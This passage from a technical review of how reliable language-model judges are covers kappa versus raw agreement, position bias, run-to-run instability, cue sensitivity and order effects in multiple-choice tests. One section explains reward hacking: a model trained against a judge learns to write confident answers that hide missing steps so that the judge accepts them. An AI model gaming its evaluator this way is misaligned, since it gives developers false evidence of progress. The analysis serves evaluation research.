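| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 85.4% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
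| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 67.6% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 79% and 85%. GPT-4 already scored 85% on a similar measure in 2023, so scores on this benchmark have barely improved in three years. People agree with each other on only about 81% of these pairs, and even a better judge can't match votes that contradict one another. JudgeBench has an answer key, which leaves room for better judges to score higher, and its scores range from 65% to 96%.

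A score of 96% on JudgeBench doesn't show that a judge can reliably choose between answers to questions it can't solve. Tan and colleagues picked the questions because GPT-4o was inconsistent on them in 2024, and a strong 2026 model can probably solve most of them. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of the questions in training.

The median flip rate rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. If Llama 3.3 70B's score in the table is typical of either order, it chose correctly in both orders on only about 54% of JudgeBench pairs. But the two strongest judges flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, which fits the earlier results on close pairs. A judge that can work out the solution can clearly tell the two JudgeBench answers apart, whereas two good chat replies on MT-Bench may look equally good to any judge.

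### Why 85% agreement can become a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement overstates judges' ability, and recommend Cohen's kappa instead. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, and both choose A half the time and B half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so

kappa = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench have kappas of only 0.48 to 0.51. Across all 21 judges, kappa is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to MT-Bench's three possible labels (A, B and tie), which put chance agreement at about a third. That can't be the reason, because a lower chance level makes kappa higher for the same raw agreement. With 85% agreement and a chance level of one third, kappa would be 0.78.

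The raw agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while the kappa figure appears to include them. Suppose people call 24 of 100 pairs ties, the share in Soumik's MT-Bench sample, and split the other 76 evenly between A and B. Suppose also that a judge never declares a tie, chooses A and B equally often, and matches people on 85% of the 76 pairs, or about 65 of them.

| Pairs counted | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
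|---|---|---|---|
| The 76 without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| All 100 | 65% | 38% | 0.43 |

The drop from 85% to 0.43 is 42 points. Correcting for chance accounts for 15 of them, and adding the ties accounts for the other 27. The share of ties in the study's own 2,391 pairs may differ, but this probably explains most of the reported gap. Results on RewardBench, which has two labels and no ties, support this explanation. Raw agreement there averages 91%, so correcting for chance should lower agreement by about 9 points, and the reported gap averages 10.

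So the study doesn't show that 34 to 41 points of the judges' agreement on MT-Bench are due to luck. When people prefer one answer, these judges pick the same one about five times in six. They are much worse at identifying pairs that people consider equal. Whether that matters depends on what the judge is used for.

The highest agreement score, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% on JudgeBench, is doubtful because it doesn't match the model's kappa of 0.84. On two balanced labels, 96.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.93, while a kappa of 0.84 would correspond to about 92% agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 has slightly lower agreement but a higher kappa, 0.88. The agreement figures may leave out some verdicts that kappa counts, such as ties declared by the judge.

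### A judge can repeat itself and still be biased

When Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench prompt repeatedly, an average of 99.5% of its runs matched its most common verdict on the pair. Yet when the answers swapped places, it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. A preference for one position can explain this combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox. Repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order, so even a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

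MiniMax's M2.7 had nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench, 18.1%, but was less repeatable. By the formula given earlier for three runs, about 11% of its verdicts would change if the same prompt were run again, compared with at most 1% of Qwen's. Chance could therefore explain more than half of MiniMax's flips but almost none of Qwen's.

The two judges differ even more on the study's measure of position bias, which is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first. MiniMax scores 0.020 and Qwen 0.192, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest value, 0.002. A judge with a low value can still flip its verdicts when the order is swapped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

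High values of this measure can also mislead. Without ties, it can't exceed half the flip rate, which would be 0.095 for Qwen. The reported figure is twice that, possibly because ties inflated it. For example, a judge that declares a tie on 20% of pairs and splits the rest evenly picks the first answer in 40% of pairs, so it scores 0.10 without preferring either position. The flip rates are therefore a safer guide to how much order matters for these judges.

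### Has position bias gone away?

Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of the two answers now makes little difference to a judge's verdict. They tested five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts, after subtracting the share that changed when the same comparison was repeated without a swap. For two judges from 2024, the figure was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o.

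The pairs were not especially easy. They came from 439 questions on topics from code to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the 2026 judges picked the preferred one only 72% to 80% of the time. The excess of at most 6% is on top of the verdicts a judge changes when it sees the same prompt again. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on these questions that way, so its flip rate could be as high as 15%.

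*BayesJudge* found that Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model in the same family, strongly preferred whichever answer came second, which seems to show the opposite. When Haiku compared summaries of news articles, its verdict depended on their order for 908 pairs, or about 91% if these were the same 1,000 pairs the researchers sampled for their main experiments. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Haiku's verdict flipped on 12% of the MT-Bench pairs and 16% of the JudgeBench pairs.

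The closeness of the pairs can explain part of this difference, because order is more likely to affect a verdict when the two summaries are close in quality. Both summaries in a pair describe the same article, and people disagreed about them so much that the majority vote of the other raters predicted an expert's label only 45% of the time. However, on the same kind of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142, and GPT-4o-mini's for 329. Haiku must therefore have been far more sensitive to order than the other two judges.

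The different prompts may explain the rest. *BayesJudge* asked for a single letter and allowed a tie, while Lukassen and colleagues had the judge write a short explanation before choosing A or B. Haiku may default to choosing by position when it has to answer immediately. Nobody has tested this by giving Haiku the same summaries with both prompts.

Percentages of this kind are also easy to misread because they don't show how often a judge's choice depends on the order of the answers. *BayesJudge* reports that Haiku favoured the second summary in 99.87% of decisive cases, but this counts only the 795 pairs on which it flipped, choosing the same position in both orders. A judge that flipped on only eight pairs out of 1,000, always towards second place, would score 100%. Haiku flipped on many pairs, so its bias is real.

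The studies suggest that order effects have become small for recent models judging ordinary chat answers. A given model may still be strongly affected on a new task, since the same judge can have a modest flip rate on one set of pairs while order determines most of its verdicts on another.

### How often the same prompt gets a different verdict

Judges don't repeat themselves exactly even at temperature 0, though in principle they should. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran every comparison ten times at temperature 0 with four judges, each fixed to one version. The comparisons used ten models' answers to 500 user requests from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, benchmarks that compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts.

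| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Incomplete |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

One likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the calculations round slightly differently depending on what else is in the batch. Ayyagari did not test this explanation. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the figures could differ on other platforms.

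The instability is concentrated in a minority of comparisons, so the average disagreement rate of 5% between two runs describes almost no individual comparison well. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Haiku 4.5 was by far the most repeatable of the four judges, but on news summaries, most of its verdicts depended on the order in which the two summaries appeared. Someone who checked only repeatability would have called it the most reliable judge.

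In Yagubyan's study, a much higher share of verdicts, 13.6%, differed from the majority. The 29 pairs were deliberately close, with both answers averaging more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. The main test also used temperature 1, at which a model chooses words at random in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 0, the share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Changes in the order of the answers may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

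The two studies also use different measures, with Yagubyan counting verdicts that differ from the majority and Ayyagari counting disagreements between two runs. If 10% of the verdicts on a pair differ from the majority, two runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Yagubyan's figures would therefore be higher on Ayyagari's measure, so the difference between the studies is larger than it looks.

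Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict gives more consistent results, but the least stable pairs need more verdicts. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%. A verdict that matches the majority of 50 can still be wrong, because the majority only shows which answer the judge usually picks.

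The wording of the prompt and the choice of judge affected verdicts about as much as chance did. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 pairs.

### Emotional tone, false citations and length

The order of the answers is one of several features that can sway a judge without making either answer better. CALM, the benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues used, tests for such effects. It starts with a pair in which one answer is known to be better, adds a cue to one answer or to the instructions, and checks whether the verdict changes. The cue may be a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, for example.

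The order of the answers affects newer judges less than it affected older ones. By the researchers' 5-point threshold, none of the five 2026 models counted as biased towards answers that most people supposedly prefer or that a famous model supposedly wrote. But the judges' overall sensitivity to cues has not fallen. Averaged over the tests, cues changed 8.6% to 11.3% of the 2026 models' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o.

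Emotional tone still makes judges less accurate. One part of CALM uses pairs in which both answers reach the correct result but one explains it more clearly. The 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time on the original pairs, but 77% to 84% of the time when one answer was padded with extra words or rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

This drop may overstate the bias. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and an explanation full of anger or fear may really be less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, possibly because some of them damaged the answer itself. Lukassen and colleagues point out that people would have to judge the same rewrites to settle this.

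Earlier tests with CALM suggested that judges favour answers that cite an authority. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the better answer, the 2026 judges tended to choose it less often. That lowers their accuracy, but penalising an invented source can be sensible, especially as some of these citations were implausible. A test with real citations would show whether judges penalise citations in general.

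Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 judges marked down a good answer when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. These findings can both be true because Norman and colleagues studied natural differences in length, where a longer answer may also contain more useful material, while Lukassen and colleagues added words without adding content.

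The correlations are also surprisingly small. With about 2,400 pairs, random variation would typically produce a correlation of about 0.016 even if length had no effect. The calculation used both orders of each pair, and the effect of length may have partly cancelled out, depending on how the researchers combined them. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length no longer matters.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

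These studies offer only weak evidence that judges favour their own output. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Ayyagari notes that this fits self-preference, but a length limit cut off some answers, and the judges may instead have treated unfinished answers differently.

Yagubyan's test has a similar ambiguity. Each pair contained an answer by GPT-4o-mini, placed first and labelled A, and one by the larger GPT-4o. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini preferred A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this mainly as a preference for first place, but acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

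A cleaner test of whether judges favour their own answers would need answers of known quality from the judge and from other models. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a judge that ranks itself first is biased or is the best model.

### Reliable rankings from unreliable verdicts

A judge can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank models well, because many of its errors average out across pairs. Suppose model X is slightly better than model Y, and a judge prefers X's answer on 55% of questions. If the verdicts are independent, X wins a majority of 100 questions about 82% of the time and a majority of 500 about 99% of the time.

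Ayyagari's results illustrate this averaging. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, it ranked the same models in the top three and top five in all ten runs on both benchmarks. With each of the four judges, no model switched between beating the reference answers overall and losing to them.

Models that are nearly tied are harder to rank. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, its top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Even Haiku 4.5, which almost never changed a verdict, had a different top five in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts could swap them.

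Much of the uncertainty in a ranking comes from the choice of requests rather than from the judge. With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate with confidence. A judge that never changed a verdict would have left the same 6 pairs unresolved, because a different set of 500 requests could have reversed their order.

Averaging also can't remove errors that always favour the same model. If X is better but the judge likes Y's style and prefers X on only 48% of questions, adding questions makes the wrong ranking more certain. Comparing judges can reveal such errors, but it can't show which judge is right. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval 2, any two of the three judges with complete results disagreed on only one to three pairs.

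Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them. These expectations may be wrong, so the result measures how much a conclusion depends on the judge, not how accurate the judges are.

A strong correlation between a judge's ranking of models and their true accuracy is therefore good evidence that the judge can compare models over many questions, but much weaker evidence that it will pick the right answer to a single question. The correlation also depends on which models are ranked, since almost any judge can tell very strong models from very weak ones.

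### Training a model to please a judge

Averaging reduces errors that are unrelated to the answers being compared. Training breaks that condition, because a model rewarded by a judge learns to produce the answers the judge favours, including those it favours by mistake. The judge can then favour the model's answers more and more often without those answers getting any better.

Suppose that, on a test of ordinary answers, a judge accepts every correct answer and 2% of the incorrect ones. If those incorrect answers share a feature, such as a confident summary that hides a missing step, a model trained with this judge can learn to write that way on every question it can't solve. The judge would then accept nearly all of the model's wrong answers, even though its accuracy on the test has not changed.

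Selecting among many attempts can have a milder version of the same effect. For example, very long searches found wrong solutions that Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scored highly. Training has a stronger effect because it makes such solutions more common.

A bias can matter in training even if it never changes a judge's choice. Lukassen and colleagues measured such biases in typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer. Emotional tone, false citations, claimed majorities and order each moved the typical model's probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its choice. A test that records only the choice would miss these shifts, but if training used the probability as a reward, each shift would change that reward.

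A rising score from the judge therefore can't show that training is working. Developers need a measure that the judge does not influence, such as an answer key, a program's test results or human checks of a sample of the answers. They also need to keep testing the judge on the trained model's newest answers, because the judge's accuracy on older ones may no longer apply.

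## Multiple-choice verification with more than two options

With k options instead of two, the chance of guessing right falls to 1/k and the number of possible orders grows to k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Four options have 24 orders, and ten have about 3.6 million.

A model can also do well by elimination. If it rules out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two, it scores about 50% without knowing any of the answers. Under the usual correction for guessing, that score would imply that it knows a third of them, because the correction assumes that a model guesses among all four options when it doesn't know the answer.

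Models seem to narrow long lists down to a few options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Qwen3-8B assessed each of 20 options separately. Three options held 99.9% of the probability on 83% of the questions in one test and 93% in another. Reordering the list mostly changed which of these few the model picked.

### Why k rotations are enough

Testing millions of orders is impractical, so researchers usually rotate the options by moving the first one to the end each time. Four options give ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option appears once in each position, so an advantage that depends only on position cancels out in the average. With k options, this takes at least k prompts, because each option can fill only one position per prompt.

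Rotations still leave the relative order uneven. A comes before B in three of the four rotations of ABCD, and A and C are never next to each other. This could matter because most models read later options with knowledge of earlier ones. Adding the four rotations of DCBA puts every option before every other one equally often, though A and C are still never adjacent. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* found that other sets of orders that put each option in each position equally often reduced bias about as well as rotations, so relative order may not matter much on average. With many options, even rotation takes many runs. *Maya a1* (2026) uses rotations for up to five options but only six random orders for 12 options.

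More orders also give a model more chances to change its answer, which makes results with different numbers of options hard to compare. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested ten decision models and divided the share of questions each model got right in every tested order by its average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this ratio was 97.8% with 4 options and 44.2% with 151.

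They take this as a sign that order matters more in longer lists. But they tested as many orders as there were options, so the second figure required 151 correct answers in a row. A model that randomly got 0.74% of its answers wrong would drop from 97.8% to 33% for that reason alone. *Consider, Then Choose* provides better evidence, because it compared only two orders however many options there were, and the flip rate still grew with the number of options.

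### Estimating a model's preference for a letter

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* showed in 2023 how much a model's score could depend on the position of the correct answer. It tested 20 models, including Llama 30B on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Llama scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% in the original order but did worse than Llama when the correct answer was always A.

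Averaging over rotations reduces this bias but takes k prompts per question. The paper's own method, PriDe, needs only one prompt for most questions. It assumes that

P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(option labelled i)

where the prior is the model's preference for a letter and the belief is how likely it would find the option without that preference. Since A always comes first, the prior also includes any preference for first place. PriDe works as follows:

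1. Ask a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all k rotations.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every letter has labelled every option once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each average. Any difference between the averages comes from the prior.
3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

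Suppose a model's priors for the letters A to D are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and its beliefs in the corresponding answers are 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 50%. The model gives A 47% and D only 24%, so it answers A. Dividing by the priors and rescaling restores D to 50%. If the priors are estimated from 5% of the questions, with four prompts for each, the method averages 1.15 prompts per question instead of 4. It doesn't require the correct answers.

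The answers that PriDe changed were mostly ones the model was unsure about, and it corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Priors estimated on one subject also worked on others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

### Order effects in newer models

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compared PriDe with their own training method, PA-GRPO, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using all 24 orders of the four options. On the hard science questions of GPQA, PriDe raised consistency by 9 to 13 points. On two easier tests, it raised consistency by at most 0.6 points and once lowered it by 1.9. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.7 to 9.3 points.

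Liu and colleagues found that PriDe had little effect on a decision model they had trained. Their training data spread the correct answers evenly across all answer positions, so the model may have had little fixed position preference to remove.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that a model can also be sensitive to order without a fixed preference. They gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions (ARC-Challenge) in every rotation of the answer options. The flip rate here is the share of questions on which the model's answer varied across rotations.

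| Model | Accuracy in one order, MMLU | Majority vote over rotations, MMLU | Flip rate, MMLU | Flip rate, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 54.7% | 30.0% |

Llama's accuracy on MMLU depended on where the correct answer was, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across the four places. When the prompt told it to reason first, this fell to 0.8 points, but the flip rate only fell to 53.3%. Llama no longer favoured any place much on average, yet more than half its answers still changed with the order. PriDe can't fix this, because it removes only a preference that is the same for every question. (Some of the flips may be chance, since hosted models don't always repeat themselves.)

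A majority vote took four times as many prompts but raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. When the models reasoned first, the vote added 3 to 5 points for three of them and nothing for GPT-4.1 mini.

Hanna and Feng also had the models score each option in a separate prompt, so the options had no order. Accuracy rose in three of eight cases and fell in the other five. Tied scores were one problem. On 5% to 21% of the MMLU questions, how the tie was broken decided whether the answer was right. Options such as "all of the above" were another problem, because a model can't assess them without seeing the other options. On the 78 MMLU questions with such an option, separate scoring was 12 to 23 points less accurate than an ordinary prompt.

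Liu and colleagues had more success with tree attention, which keeps all the options in one prompt but prevents each from attending to the others. The model processes every option as if it came directly after the question, so the order of the options can't affect the result. Adding tree attention to their finished decision model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, but training with it from the start did not reduce accuracy.

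Training a model to make decisions may reduce order effects. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), decision models gave the same answer across three random orders of the options on 66% to 80% of image questions, compared with 55% to 57% for ordinary models. Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite on pairs when they compared two decision models with the Qwen model they were built on, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

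### Finding the answer without the question

Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new questions. The last column below shows the results after the usual correction for guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
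| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of MMLU's four, yet its options contain more clues to the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a model are easier to tell apart from the correct one. The trained model also scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%), even though GoldenSwag is a corrected version of HellaSwag meant to contain fewer such clues.

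One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly. Nine options are in joules per kelvin, and the tenth, which is correct, is 0 with no unit. A model could pick it just because it looks different.

These results show that the clues exist, but not that models normally use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Gemma 3 27B did not use the clue in the entropy question. It calculated the entropy change of the gas but not of its surroundings, and got 2.88. That wasn't among the options, which might have exposed the mistake, but the model chose 3.2 as the closest.

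### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics questions from the MATH dataset, where a program can check the answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

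| How Qwen2.5-7B's answers were marked | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model matches the free answer to a reference | 0.97 |

Multiple choice mostly erred by giving credit for questions the model got wrong in its free answers. Checking each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the correct 52%, but often credited the wrong questions.

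The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two multiple-choice methods. They require the model to attempt the question again, while the other two methods grade the free answer that the program checked. A model that solves a question only some of the time may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Measuring how well two free attempts agree would show how much of the difference comes from this inconsistency.

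Two of the researchers graded about 800 free-form answers per test by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a selected part of GPQA. They kept only questions with one specific correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When given a reference answer to match against, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other.

Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points when models had to write their own answers, and the best model scored about 60%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may lose less. The rankings also changed. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell sharply on GPQA-Diamond.

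A multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model could produce the answers itself. A model can score 41% on MMLU-Pro, four times the guessing rate, without reading the questions. Rotating the options doesn't solve this, because clues such as a missing unit move with the option. A model that relies on them can be right in every order.

How much this matters depends on how the model will be used. If it will pick from a fixed list, such as the departments that could handle a customer's request, a multiple-choice test with realistic options measures the relevant skill. Free answers are a better test if people will ask it open questions, but grading them by answer matching requires questions that make sense without their options and have one correct answer, and fewer than half of the original questions met these conditions.

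### When no option is correct

If every option is wrong, a forced choice returns a wrong answer however good the judge is. The judge may even pick the same wrong answer whatever order the options are presented in, so being chosen doesn't show that an answer is correct. This problem is common when a system selects among a model's own attempts, as in Guan and Du's tests on Humanity's Last Exam.

Labruna and colleagues tested such a case by offering models two irrelevant answers and telling them to pick the more plausible one even if neither was right. Llama 3.1 8B replied with something other than A or B on about 25% of the questions, and Gemini 2 on about 23%. Both did this less than 1% of the time when a passage supported one of the answers.

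An invalid reply is an unreliable sign that no option is correct. Labruna and colleagues interpret the invalid replies as the models rejecting both answers, but Gemma 3 12B almost always chose one. Llama also gave invalid replies on 27% of the questions in another version, where there was no passage and the correct answer was the second option.

The researchers suggest adding a third option, "neither response is valid". The model must then verify each answer instead of only comparing them, which gets harder with more options. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, judges every option correctly on 66% of four-option questions and 35% of ten-option questions.

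Hanna and Feng's 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above" or "none of the above" are a test of this. GPT-4.1 mini got 76% of them right, compared with 82% of all the MMLU questions, and Qwen2.5 7B got 64%, compared with 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama scored only about one percentage point lower on these questions than overall. The sample is small and mixes "all" options with "none" options, so it is weak evidence of how well models notice that every other option is wrong.

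### Order effects when scoring against a written scale

Pointwise judging removes the order of the candidates, but the scoring instructions can have an order too. A rubric describes the kind of answer that earns each score from 1 to 5, and the judge picks the description that fits best. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this is a multiple-choice question with five options.

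Six open-weight judges scored four sets of texts, with the scores listed in ten orders: the five rotations of 1 to 5 and the five rotations of 5 to 1. Each score appears twice in each place, so a judge without position bias would pick each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first place 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

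When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score, by 0.2 to 0.5 points for most judges and by 0.8 in the worst case.

Scores averaged over the ten orders correlated better with human ratings than scores averaged over ten repetitions of the standard order. The improvement was statistically significant in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and test, and the average was never significantly worse. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. A few orders are enough for most judges, since three gave about 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%.

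Some of this improvement may come from finer scores rather than from reduced position bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, so repeating the same prompt usually gives the same whole number, while averaging over different orders gives scores such as 3.4.

When the researchers ranked four answers to the same prompt, the top answer under the standard order differed from the top answer under the ten-order average on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties between whole-number scores may also help explain these changes. A system that picks the best answer using scores from the standard order will often pick a different one than it would using the average.

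Changing the prompt helped less than averaging. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, and writing the scale as continuous prose instead of a list made the bias about 20% stronger. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five possible scores, rather than two or nine.
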